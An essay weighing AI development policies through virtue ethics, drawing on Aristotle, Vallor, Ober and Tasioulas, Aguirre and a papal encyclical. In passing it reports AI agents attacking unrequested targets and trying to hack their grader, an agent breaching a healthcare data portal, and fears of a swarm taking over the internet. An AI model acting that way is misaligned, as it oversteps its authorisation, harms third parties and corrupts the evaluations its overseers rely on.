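# Virtue ethics as a basis for decisions about developing powerful AI

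## Virtue ethics and the decision it is asked to guide

Virtue ethics is an approach to moral philosophy that judges conduct by the character and practical wisdom it shows. It goes back to Plato and Aristotle in the West and to Confucius and Mencius in the East. It became less influential in the nineteenth century, and English-speaking philosophers revived it from the late 1950s. More recently, people have used its vocabulary to argue about whether, and how fast, anyone should build more powerful AI. They call plans prudent or reckless, accuse developers of hubris, and ask for courage or a middle way. This argument is about what people should do, which is a separate question from what character developers should give an AI system.

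Four policies compete:

- Build AI only as limited tools. Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, ask for "intelligent tools" that help people and communities live well, instead of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches the human intellect across its whole range.
- Prohibit superintelligence, that is, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the language of virtue this is a plea for humility: people should not make what they cannot expect to control.
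- Build at a measured pace. The chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made this case in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants developers to slow the gains in capability, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up.
- Build as fast as possible. On this view delay is itself a moral failure, and a timid one, because sick and poor people go on waiting for help that AI could bring.

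Limiting AI to tools and prohibiting superintelligence both restrict what anyone may build, and one person could favour both. Pacing and full speed concern how fast development should go.

Individual researchers, companies and governments all have to choose among these policies. A researcher decides whether to take a job, keep it, or refuse a particular task. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls that early in his career he found it a "haunting question" whether to work on AI at all. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, an employee quit Anthropic over safety concerns days before the September essay came out. A company decides what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. A government decides what the law allows. So far the US government has mostly relied on voluntary commitments.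 Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that President Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

People also disagree about which of the three should have the last word. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But Karpf observes that Amodei's own company is winning that race, and thinks the public should stop entrusting him with so much power.

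The choice is pressing because of what AI models can now do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took. In METR's original results, the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the rapid gains continue and are getting harder to measure. The models' judgement lags behind these gains. Newsroom America reported that METR staff had models design new AI evaluations and found none of the evaluations useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring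 philosophical arguments.

AI is also speeding up AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at the company was about twice its historical rate, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Based on that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The four policies concern whether to have such a slowdown.

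Amodei adds a second reason for urgency. In what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the system that graded them. No one was hurt. In September, he feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

### Character, wisdom and cleverness

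A virtue, such as courage or honesty, is a settled disposition to see, feel, choose and act well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) stresses that this involves much more than a habit of good behaviour. Someone who deals honestly only because cheats get caught is not an honest person. An honest person treats "that would be a lie" as a reason in itself, and the same concern shows in the friends she picks and the jokes she doesn't laugh at. So it would be rash to credit anyone with a virtue on the strength of one act, or of several similar acts, without knowing the reasons behind them. A company that publishes an embarrassing test result might do so out of honesty, or because it guessed that the result would leak.

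Virtue comes in degrees, and most decent people have blind spots. Aristotle and his followers also distinguish full virtue from strength of will. A fully virtuous person does the right thing without having to resist a desire to do otherwise. On this view, how much credit someone deserves for a hard choice depends on what made it hard. An executive who delays a launch while investors threaten to leave deserves more admiration for acting well in difficult circumstances. If the delay is hard because she craves being first, it is still the right thing to do, but the craving is a flaw in her character.

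Good dispositions need to be guided by practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek), the ability to judge well what to do in a particular situation, including which ends are worth pursuing. Aristotle devotes most of Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* to it. His model is the Athenian statesman Pericles, who could see what was good for himself and for people in general. Without practical wisdom, kindness and bravery can do harm, and Aristotle compares a person who lacks it to a strong body that stumbles badly because it cannot see. He also thinks practical wisdom takes a long time to acquire, because action deals in particulars, which become familiar only through experience. Young people can still become fine mathematicians, since mathematics deals in abstractions. Nobody has experience of superintelligence, so even a wise person has less to draw on in decisions about it than in war or medicine.

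Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, by which he means skill at reaching a goal, whether the goal is good or bad. A bad man who is clever can reason without a slip from what he wants to how to get it. He will then have deliberated correctly, in a sense, and got himself a great evil. Practical wisdom includes this skill, but it also requires a true grasp of the goal, and Aristotle argues that only a good person has that, because vice distorts the starting point of the reasoning. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good. (He holds the converse too: nobody is good in the strict sense without practical wisdom.)

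Suppose a team sets out to double a model's score on a coding test and does so in a month. The team has shown cleverness. Whether it has also shown practical wisdom depends on whether the higher score was worth having at that moment, given what the team gave up for it, and the score doesn't measure that. Aristotle marks the difference in another way. In a craft, someone who makes a mistake on purpose is better than someone who makes it unwittingly, but in matters of practical wisdom the deliberate mistake is worse. An engineer who deliberately builds a faulty demonstration model may be an excellent engineer, but a person who deliberately does wrong isn't practically wise.

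In *Book 2*, Aristotle also makes practical wisdom the standard in his doctrine of the mean. The doctrine holds that each virtue of character lies between a vice of excess and a vice of deficiency, at the point that a person of practical wisdom would determine.

Practical wisdom ultimately aims at flourishing (*eudaimonia*), which means living well as a human being over a whole life. The usual translation, "happiness", can mislead, because people are generally the authority on whether they feel happy but can be wrong about whether they are flourishing, just as they can be wrong about their health. On Aristotle's view, a flourishing life consists largely in exercising the virtues, though it also needs some external goods that depend on luck. An Aristotelian may therefore see a loss in an AI system that an economist counts as a gain, if it makes everyone richer but leaves them with less occasion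 to reason, to work at something worthwhile or to look after one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that flourishing is a value-laden notion, and people with different views of life may find no outside standard to settle their disagreements about it. People who want to develop AI at full speed and people who want only limited tools can both sincerely say that they support flourishing.

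The last concept is the exemplar, a person whose conduct others take as a standard of virtue. Some philosophers use exemplars as a teaching aid, while Linda Zagzebski makes them the foundation of her ethical theory. She argues that people identify good people before they have any criteria of goodness. They admire some of those around them and want to be like them, and they work out the virtues by comparing the cases. This approach suits a new problem for which no one has written the rules. It also means that people who admire different figures, such as a founder who took a great gamble or a scientist who walked away from one, will start from different ideas of what is good.

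### One engineer, three theories

The two main rivals of virtue ethics are consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and duty-based ethics (deontology), which judges them by moral rules. One case shows how they differ. A manager asks an engineer to begin training a new version of a model. Colleagues need another six weeks to finish the safety tests, and the manager doesn't want to wait.

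A consequentialist compares expected outcomes. Suppose the delay would lose 10 units of benefit because medical research would come later. Suppose also that the finished tests would lead to repairs that cut the chance of a disaster from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, and that the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm. Waiting then prevents an expected 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units of harm and loses 10 units of benefit, so the engineer should wait. But suppose a rival firm is about to train a similar model whatever she does, so that her waiting lowers the overall chance of disaster only from 3 per cent to 2.5. Waiting then prevents an expected 5 units of harm, and she should go ahead. The reasoning is orderly, but the answer depends on numbers that nobody in her position knows.

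A deontologist asks which duties bind her. If the company has promised the public that it will finish its tests before it trains further, starting now would break that promise. It may also wrong the people it exposes to serious risk without their agreement, even if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. The rival firm matters much less here, since another company's conduct doesn't release anyone from a promise. But she also has duties to her employer, and she will have to decide which duties take priority.

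A virtue ethicist asks whether the engineer's action would be reckless, honest, loyal or cowardly. The answer depends on the details, so the engineer should find out which tests are missing. If they concern cyberattacks, and the previous version behaved badly in that area, starting the run is reckless. If they only repeat tests that the model has passed twice, refusing may be fussy or self-important. If she believes the run is reckless but keeps quiet for the sake of her bonus, she is a coward, even if the run goes well. How she raises the problem also matters. Whether she should go first to the manager or to a newspaper depends on how the manager has dealt with earlier warnings.

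Consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics might all tell the engineer to wait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that every plausible moral theory has something to say about consequences, rules and virtues, and that a virtuous person keeps the likely consequences in mind, since otherwise she would be thoughtless and short-sighted. The theories differ over which concept is basic. A consequentialist can call honesty a virtue because it tends to have good results. A deontologist can define virtues as the traits of people who reliably do their duty. A virtue ethicist explains at least some other moral notions in terms of virtue, and doesn't define virtue in terms of results or duty. Critics object that this leaves the engineer with no usable instruction.

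### Three accounts of right action

Virtue ethicists disagree about what makes an action right. In 1999, Rosalind Hursthouse gave the most influential answer, that an action is right if it is what a virtuous agent would characteristically do in the circumstances. "Characteristically" means in character, so a good person's lapse doesn't count as right. The person who acts need not be virtuous. A vain engineer who stops a dangerous training run does the right thing if a virtuous engineer would have stopped it too.

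Michael Slote judges an action by the motives of the person who actually performs it. On his account, right actions come from good motives, and wrong ones come from motives that are bad or not good enough. Critics object that Slote has trouble separating doing the right thing from doing it for the right reason. The vain engineer stops the run to look important, so Slote has trouble saying that she still acted rightly.

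In Christine Swanton's theory, every virtue has a field, the part of life it deals with, and a target, what it aims to achieve there. Courage deals with threats and aims to control fear and handle danger. Generosity deals with sharing time, talents and possessions, and aims to do so in ways that benefit others. An act is generous if it hits the target of generosity, and it is right if it is virtuous overall, taking all the relevant virtues into account. How hard the target is to hit depends on how strictly one reads the theory. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Target Centred Virtue Ethics* gives Swanton's list of what hitting it can involve: the right circumstance, manner, time, extent, reasons, people or objects, and instruments. Swanton also distinguishes three possible thresholds for a right act, which may have to be the best available, good enough, or merely not vicious overall. Brunozzi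 and Brys (2023), in *Target-centred virtue ethics*, dispute that this account of rightness belongs only to Swanton's school. If they are correct, an Aristotelian could adopt it too.

The three accounts can lead to different judgments of a well-intentioned launch that ends in disaster. Suppose a company's leaders release a powerful model because they sincerely want to speed up the search for new drugs. Within a week, criminals get around its safeguards and use it to shut down hospitals in several countries. In one version of the story, the leaders ran every test a careful expert would have asked for, and no one could have foreseen the weakness. In the other, they skipped two months of testing because they were sure of the good they would do.

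On Slote's account, the careful launch was right because the motives were good. Hursthouse would very likely agree, since a virtuous agent with the same information would also have released the model, and virtue doesn't make anyone infallible. Swanton's account allows more than one verdict. The leaders aimed to benefit patients but harmed them, so the launch missed the target of benevolence by a wide margin. The launch was therefore wrong, through no fault of theirs, if a right action has to be the best one available, but it may still be right if an action only has to avoid being vicious overall.

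The leaders in the careless version did wrong on both Hursthouse's and Swanton's accounts. On Hursthouse's, a virtuous agent would not have skipped the tests, and on Swanton's, the launch missed the aims of both prudence and benevolence. Slote's test of motives seems to make the launch right, because the leaders really did want to help the sick. He can reply that people who care about patients also care whether their plan will hurt those patients, so leaders who didn't bother to find out had less good motives than they believed. This is a reasonable answer to plain negligence, but it works less well for leaders who cared a great deal and checked what they thought needed checking, but judged that badly. Their failing was in practical wisdom, which has no obvious place in a test of motives.

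Good luck is also a problem for Swanton's account. Suppose a third company skips the tests out of greed, nothing goes wrong, and its model helps to cure a disease. Slote condemns the launch, and so does Hursthouse if a virtuous agent would have waited. Swanton's account could count the launch as right because it happened to turn out well, unless "the right reasons" and "the right manner" are part of the target. But the more of these conditions the target includes, the closer the account comes to Hursthouse's.

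Part of the disagreement is about the word "right", which philosophers use for the best action, a commendable one, or one that deserves no blame. The careful launch was blameless, but it was plainly not the best thing that could have happened. Kawall (2021), in *Virtue Ethics, Narrative, and Revisionary Accounts of Rightness*, discusses a related defence by Daniel Russell, who argues that prominent critics have misunderstood what virtue ethicists mean by "right action". Other virtue ethicists would give up the word. Talbot Brewer, following Elizabeth Anscombe and Alasdair MacIntyre, thinks the modern idea of right and wrong action carries assumptions that virtue ethics can do without. On that view, it is enough to call the careless launch reckless and presumptuous, without also judging whether it was wrong.

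The accounts differ in how much they help someone decide about a launch beforehand, rather than judge it afterwards. Because the outcome is not yet known, a person who accepts Swanton's standard must ask which option looks most likely to hit the targets, and estimating that well is a large part of what Hursthouse's virtuous agent does. Slote's test can be applied beforehand, but mainly by the people whose motives are in question. A regulator, or a member of the public reading a company's announcement, has to infer those motives.

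## The case for building AI only as a tool for human flourishing

*AI Ethics with Aristotle* is a white paper by Josiah Ober, a historian of ancient political thought at Stanford, and John Tasioulas, a philosopher who was directing Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI when they wrote it. The paper is part of the Lyceum Project, named after Aristotle's school in Athens. Ober and Tasioulas begin with what human beings are like, then ask what sort of AI such beings have reason to build.

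### The argument in seven steps

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human beings have a distinctive nature. They are social animals who reason together, through language, about right and wrong as well as about advantage. No existing AI system shares this nature.
2. To flourish is largely to exercise those capacities well, in company with others.
3. A political community exists to give every member the conditions for flourishing, which include freedom and a real part in governing.
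4. Technology is worth having only for the human goods it serves. Growth and innovation aren't goods of that kind, since selling addictive drugs adds to growth and a new weapon of mass destruction is an innovation.
5. AI serves human goods when people choose the ends and the acceptable means, then use AI to act more effectively. It does damage when it systematically replaces people in work, politics, art and personal relations.
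6. A machine with the full range of human reason would probably have a moral status of its own, so nobody could rightly use it as a tool.
7. People should therefore build "intelligent tools", and should not try to create artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Some people who don't start from Aristotle also support Step 4. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argue that the public, which funds and fuels AI, should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn of their own technology's dangers.

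The first five steps lead to a rule about how to use AI. A hospital could follow that rule with a very general system, as long as its doctors kept making the decisions. Only step 6 is an argument against building AGI at all, and it comes from Aristotle's worst mistake.

In the *Politics*, Aristotle wrote that if shuttles could weave cloth by themselves, masters would have no need of slaves. Since no such shuttles existed, he argued that some people were slaves "by nature". He thought they could carry out complicated orders but couldn't work out which ends were worth pursuing, so they were better off under a master. Yet he admitted that an observer couldn't tell a natural slave from anyone else, and the slaves he knew talked, suffered and reasoned. Ober and Tasioulas think he held on to the theory because he saw no other way to supply the goods that a just society needs. A company that has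 spent billions on a tireless AI worker has a similar motive to decide that the worker has no interests of its own.

Ober had made the comparison before. *Ethics in AI with Aristotle* (2022) proposed ancient history as a third resource for thinking about AI, alongside analytic philosophy and speculative fiction. In the white paper, the comparison leads to a harsh judgement on much of AI safety. If AGI would have rights, then planning how to control it and align it with human purposes looks like planning for "a new race of slaves".

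Whether the charge of slavery holds depends on what developers build. The AGI that Ober and Tasioulas describe matches every part of human thinking, including moral judgement. A company might instead build a system that beats people at nearly every paid task but has no point of view, and using that system would enslave no one. On their account, the main difference between people and machines is the capacity to reason. They say only that this capacity may require consciousness, which leaves it unclear how to treat a machine that reasons well and feels nothing. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, points out that legal systems have long granted personhood to non-human entities, most prominently corporations, so the law could give AI a status between property and citizen. But a status granted for convenience wouldn't show whether the owner was wronging the machine. The remaining worry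 is that a developer may be unable to tell whether a machine has interests, just as Aristotle couldn't tell who was a natural slave. That uncertainty is a reason to hold back, though a weaker one than knowing that the machine has them.

### Why safety is not enough

Ober and Tasioulas object to safety as the main aim of regulation, because in practice it means preventing death and physical injury. A regulator with only that aim could overlook an employer who uses AI to watch his staff constantly, or a lender whose model discriminates, because neither injures anyone physically. The regulator also couldn't judge whether a risk was worth taking, because that depends on what good the system would do. Ober and Tasioulas also fear that the word "safety" makes political choices, such as how much efficiency to give up for fairness, look like engineering problems. These choices are judgements about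 values. They deny that there are experts in such judgements, and want an informed public to make them.

They grant that the Bletchley declaration also mentions human rights and sustainable development, and that "safety", a word nobody could oppose, may have helped persuade China to take part. Their complaint is fair against a regulator who thinks only about injuries, but it doesn't show that safety deserves less weight than it gets. They quote Aristotle's remark that the state came about to secure life and continues in order to secure the good life, but people must stay alive to live well.

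The white paper makes one concrete proposal for regulation, a human right to a human decision. This right would apply to decisions that seriously affect someone's rights, duties or basic interests, such as those about prison sentences, jobs, loans or places in the queue for treatment. The proposal would bar AI from making some of these decisions and allow it to make others only if the person affected could opt out beforehand or appeal to a human afterwards.

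The courts show the drawback of such a right. India has a backlog of 30 million cases and Brazil one of 100 million, and an AI judge might be quick, cheap and consistent. Ober and Tasioulas doubt that it would decide well, but because AI judges may improve, they base their case on how a decision is made. A litigant wants the reasons in the judgment to be the reasons that produced it. A system called Lex Machina predicts the outcome of patent cases about as well as leading patent lawyers, but it uses facts such as the judge's name and the sum at stake, which don't justify a decision. A litigant also wants somebody to answer for the decision. And when a human judge shows mercy to a man who had a brutal childhood, the mercy comes from a fellow human being who might have ended up in his place, which would not be true if a machine passed the same sentence.

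The argument from mercy would apply even to a conscious machine, so better technology doesn't weaken it. Still, a defendant who has spent years in jail waiting for a hearing may care more about how soon it happens than about who presides. An opt-out, unlike a ban, respects his choice, which may be why Ober and Tasioulas don't exclude AI judges. They admit their case is not conclusive, and would let countries differ over which decisions the right covers.

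Governments have moved some way in this direction. On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted its first detailed resolution devoted solely to AI and human rights. Yuval Shany, who has argued for a right to a human decision, describes it in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. The preamble calls for human agency to remain central and for "meaningful human oversight". Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. Oversight is less than Ober and Tasioulas ask for, because an official who can review an automated refusal is overseeing it even if the applicant never gets to speak to anyone.

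### Vallor's technomoral virtues

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, asks what sort of people could make good decisions about technology. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), she argues that technologies now change so fast, and combine in so many ways, that people can't see where they lead, a condition she calls "acute technosocial opacity". When engineers first put cameras in telephones, nobody could have predicted what this would do to friendship, policing or politics once social media arrived. Opacity makes decisions harder for consequentialists, who need forecasts, and for ethicists who rely on fixed rules, because people wrote those rules for older circumstances. Vallor concludes that nothing can substitute for practical wisdom and that as many people as possible need it.

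In *Technology and the Virtues*, Shannon Vallor compares the Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist traditions. They disagree about the good life, but she finds that they largely agree that people become good by forming habits, examining themselves, learning to notice what matters in a situation, and extending their concern to the right beings in the right way. From this she derives twelve "technomoral" virtues, which are familiar virtues such as honesty and justice, adapted to the demands of new technology.

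Vallor defines courage as a reliable disposition towards "intelligent fear and hope" about the moral and material dangers and opportunities of emerging technologies. A developer who laughs off a warning and a campaigner who can't imagine that AI might do any good both lack courage by this definition. She defines humility as recognising the real limits of human technical knowledge and ability, feeling wonder at a universe that can still surprise people, and giving up the blind faith that new technology always brings more mastery. An engineer who assumes that his team will learn to control a system once they have built it lacks this humility. People could accept both definitions and still disagree about which AI policy to adopt.

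A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews admires Vallor's book but thinks she overstates what is new. Factories upset family life and moral education long before computers did. The reviewer also suggests that some items on her list, such as flexibility, may be features of every virtue rather than separate virtues, and notes that she leaves most of the virtues' content to be worked out. People also need exemplars they trust to learn virtue, and social change has made such exemplars harder to identify.

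Opacity is also a problem for Vallor's own answer, since practical wisdom depends on experience and nobody has experience of a technology they can't foresee. She could reply that wise people notice their mistakes sooner and change course. This is a good reply when the mistake can be undone, as with most features of a social network, but it is much less reassuring about a system that might escape human control.

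In their white paper, Ober and Tasioulas draw political conclusions from a single account of human nature. Vallor instead works from three traditions whose exemplars would criticise much in one another, and she offers a way to grow wiser without giving a verdict on AGI.

They also differ about AGI. Ober and Tasioulas take the prospect seriously enough to argue against it, while Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, attacks the language people use to discuss it. AI systems, she writes, have no consciousness and feel neither pain nor love, and a machine doesn't become more than human by solving problems faster. In 2023 she put this to Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who warns that people may lose control of "superhuman" systems. She shares his concern about putting powerful, unreliable AI into infrastructure and defence, but she thinks the word "superhuman"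 teaches people to undervalue their own agency and autonomy. If her description is right, a company that uses today's systems as tools doesn't wrong them by doing so. The systems may still be unsafe, since software can break into a hospital's computers without having an inner life.

### Can a general system remain a tool?

For Ober and Tasioulas, people use a tool only after they have settled the moral ends and means. A general chatbot can meet this condition if it answers a doctor's questions and leaves the choice of treatment to her. An agent that works alone for a day is a harder case because it chooses hundreds of means, some of which matter morally, as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident showed. *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert* (Shao, 2026) mentions another OpenAI agent that reportedly breached a data portal linked to Australia's public healthcare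 system in June. Nigel Shadbolt, the expert in the title, told Shao that highly capable systems could cheat, hack or obtain credentials in ways their developers hadn't anticipated. A system that does this is not behaving as a tool in Ober and Tasioulas's sense, even if a person chose its goal.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) has a more useful test than generality, which doesn't seem to be the problem on its own. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. He treats AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. "Tool AI" can be very capable as long as it doesn't combine all three. A superhuman chess program is intelligent but narrow. A chatbot that only answers questions may be general and intelligent, but it has little autonomy.

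By this test, a general system can remain a tool if people keep its autonomy low, but that will be hard. A developer can turn a general model into an agent just by adding software that lets it act repeatedly without waiting for instructions. Firms that check every step will work more slowly than firms that don't, and someone who approves forty steps an hour is hardly choosing the means. So a general system will stay a tool only as long as the people who run it show restraint, whether by choice or because the law requires it.

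The white paper's hopes for democracy raise a similar difficulty. Ober and Tasioulas admire ancient Athens, where a council of 500 citizens, chosen by lottery, set the agenda for an assembly of thousands. They suggest AI could help a modern state do something similar by selecting random panels of citizens, giving everyone the same information in a form each can follow, and circulating proposals likely to win wide support. They want responsible people to monitor the system and warn that an elite could capture it. But a system that selects which facts and proposals citizens see already influences which ends they choose.

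### Cures that cost people their work

Suppose an AI system finds cures for several cancers and leaves most medical researchers with nothing to do. The white paper by Ober and Tasioulas contains considerations on both sides. They write warmly about AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Near the end of a lecture on AlphaFold, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would finally turn to ethics. Ober and Tasioulas comment that the lecture had been about ethics from the start, because health and scientific understanding are among the great human goods.

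Ober and Tasioulas also value work highly, because it gives people achievement, a kind of friendship with colleagues, self-esteem, and an understanding of the world that comes from struggling with it. A universal basic income would replace the wages but not these other goods. Some philosophers suggest that people without jobs could find achievement in difficult games. Ober and Tasioulas answer that achievement depends partly on how much the thing achieved is worth, and getting a ball into a hole is worth very little compared with nursing the sick.

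This answer succeeds against anyone who would refuse the cures to save the jobs. If medical research is a great achievement largely because it helps patients, then researchers who kept a better machine out of the laboratory would be treating medicine as a game and letting patients suffer for it. The argument for tools opposes *systematic* replacement, so it doesn't exclude a system that cures cancer. A community might reasonably give up one profession to end a disease, but refuse to give up nearly all of them for higher output. For cases between these two, Ober and Tasioulas think that health and achievement have no common scale, and that different communities can reasonably make different choices. They want workers to have a voice in those choices, and give Germany's system of worker representation on company boards as an example.

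They would presumably also ask whether a narrower tool could find the same cures. Aguirre is confident that it could, and says AI tools can provide the beneficial technologies people hope for without AGI. AlphaFold is some evidence for this, but nobody knows how far it generalises. If Aguirre is wrong, people will die under the policy who could have been saved, and the white paper doesn't estimate how many. It cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 expected AI to add only about 1 per cent to GDP over ten years. If the gains are that small, holding back sacrifices little. The recent acceleration of AI research doesn't refute a forecast about GDP, but it makes it riskier to assume the gains will be small.

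### The argument after two more years of AI

In 2024, Ober and Tasioulas did not expect AI to acquire human-like understanding in the foreseeable future, and they called fears of extinction "seriously over-hyped". But they said that neither possibility could be ruled out.

The first claim has become less plausible for intellectual ability. A speaker at an Oxford colloquium in January said that even Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, can now use AI to add value to his work (Institute for Ethics in AI, 2026). The speaker routinely used it himself to work out arguments in theoretical philosophy. The claim remains more plausible for judgement, which still lags behind the models' other abilities. For example, the agents in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident were clever but lacked practical wisdom.

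Ober now seems more open to the idea of human-like machines. The white paper called a conscious, autonomous AGI "far-fetched". According to the Hoover Institution's *Hoover Daily Report* (2026), he wrote in February that a machine that reasons and feels as people do is "not unthinkable", and he returned to Aristotle's views on slavery to ask how people would treat such a machine.

In their white paper, Ober and Tasioulas give several reasons for discounting extinction. One is that a true AGI would surely not be so morally obtuse as to kill everyone to make paper clips. But they also stress that cleverness is different from practical wisdom. A system that was very clever but had no practical wisdom wouldn't count as AGI by their definition, and it could still kill people. They also suggest that a being with a different nature would have a different morality, and they give the Greek gods as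 an example. This is not reassuring, because those gods often treated human beings cruelly.

They also trace the fear of extinction to utilitarianism, and to the belief that the welfare of people thousands of years from now counts as much as that of people alive today. Some people do reason that way, but the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks reasons almost in the opposite direction. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he fears that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a cosmos full of blissful AIs. An Aristotelian can also fear extinction without counting future generations, because the death of everyone now alive would end every friendship and every political community.

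In the incidents of 2026, AI systems did serious harm that no person intended. This makes the fear of extinction harder to dismiss, although it doesn't show that extinction is likely.

The conclusion holds without either premise. Step 1 requires only that AI lacks a human nature, which includes a body, mortality and a life among other people, and greater ability doesn't supply these. The argument doesn't depend on playing down extinction, and it is most distinctive when everyone survives. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large company and expected a superintelligence, benevolent if all went well, to rule over people permanently. He didn't want this, but he preferred it to his greatest fear, which was that everyone might die. Even if everyone in such a future were rich and healthy, an Aristotelian couldn't call it a success, because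 people would no longer govern themselves. In a talk in Athens (*Why AI Is A Threat*, 2025), Tasioulas said that each person has a responsibility to decide for themselves how to live. *Tool or Tyrant*, from the Cosmos Institute, one of the white paper's funders, calls the danger "soft despotism", a weakening of human autonomy by centralising forces.

"Build tools, not AGI" is harder for companies to follow now than it was in 2024. It meant giving up something that Ober and Tasioulas thought was remote, but now it means stopping short of something that companies may reach soon, and some of them won't do that voluntarily. The white paper leaves the means of enforcement to others.

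### Aguirre's case from risk

Aguirre explains how to enforce such a policy. The most powerful AI systems need huge amounts of computing, on specialised chips that only a handful of companies make. He wants governments to track that computing and set hard caps on how much anyone may use to train or run a model. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had taken care. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from strict liability. Regulators would demand the strongest safety guarantees for the most dangerous systems.

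His reasons are mostly about danger. He fears that AGI would concentrate power in a few companies, make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop, push rival states towards war, and escape control. He thinks many of these risks would remain even if developers learned to make AI reliably do what people want. He also dislikes the idea of people building their own replacement. This objection isn't about risk, and it brings him close to Ober and Tasioulas.

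For now, someone could consistently hold both views, but they would conflict if researchers learned how to control AI. Aguirre leaves room for humanity to decide, deliberately and together, to build more powerful and independent systems once it knows how to do so safely. For Ober and Tasioulas, better control wouldn't remove the objection to AGI. If the machine had the moral status they expect, keeping it under perfect control would be a form of slavery.

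## The case for holding back out of humility

Some critics, unlike Aguirre, think the real fault is expecting to control superintelligence. They regard building it as hubris, because people overrate their own power and wisdom and take on something they can't master. These critics usually favour prohibition, as in the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban until there is strong public support for the work and broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

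Aristotle didn't count humility as a virtue. In Book IV of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he praises the man who thinks himself worthy of great things and is worthy of them. He criticises both the vain man, who claims more than he deserves, and the man who claims too little. Christian writers made humility a virtue. An Aristotelian can still accuse developers of vanity, of claiming an ability they don't have, but that accusation is partly factual and would fail if they did have the ability. Some critics of hubris object to the ambition even if it would succeed.

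### Babel and the acceptance of limits

Pope Leo XIV gives the religious form of the argument in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical, or letter setting out Catholic teaching. Paragraph 1 describes a choice between a new Tower of Babel and a city where God and humanity live together. Paragraph 7 retells the Genesis story, in which people with a single language, technology and direction are afraid of being scattered. They build a tower to reach the heavens and "make a name" for themselves, but end up unable to understand one another. Leo blames their pride and their claim to need nobody else.

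In paragraph 8 Leo contrasts the builders of Babel with Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem after the Babylonian exile. Nehemiah first examined the ruins in silence, then gave each family a section of wall and listened to their concerns. Both stories are about building, and in paragraph 9 Leo denies that the main choice is between "yes" and "no" to technology. What matters is why people build and who takes part. A few private companies racing one another look more like Babel than Jerusalem, but the comparison doesn't rule out a slow public project with the same goal.

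Leo XIV comes closer to an objection in principle when he writes about human limits. In paragraph 12 he asks people to accept their weaknesses "without considering them an error to be corrected". He explains in paragraphs 118 and 119 that people often flourish through their limits, because they learn compassion through illness, failure and loss, and discover that others will stand by them. In paragraph 126 he concludes that humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed". He must be objecting to the hope of leaving the human condition behind, rather than to machines outperforming people at a task, since he grants in paragraph 99 that AI often does so already. Someone who wanted superintelligence only as a research tool could say she didn't share that hope.

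He asks developers for transparency, responsibility towards the communities they affect, and care that what they are cultivating is a genuine good (paragraph 111). "Cultivating" refers back to his observation that developers create the conditions in which an AI system grows and don't design every detail, so basic facts about how it works remain unknown (paragraph 98). He warns researchers that if they look only at their own sector, they may mistake their work for something morally neutral (paragraph 209). He asks governments for strong legal frameworks and independent oversight (paragraph 106), and for an international agreement to curb the technological arms race in warfare (paragraph 200).

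He is less clear about wanting slower *development* than the talk of Babel suggests. In paragraph 106 he defends "at times, a slower pace in adopting AI", which concerns how quickly hospitals, employers and governments start using it. In paragraph 107 he calls for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", which is broad enough to include development. In paragraph 110 he criticises the race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets, which is certainly about development. But he doesn't set a pace, name a dangerous level of capability or ask for a halt in any of these paragraphs, so supporters of pacing and supporters of prohibition could quote them equally well.

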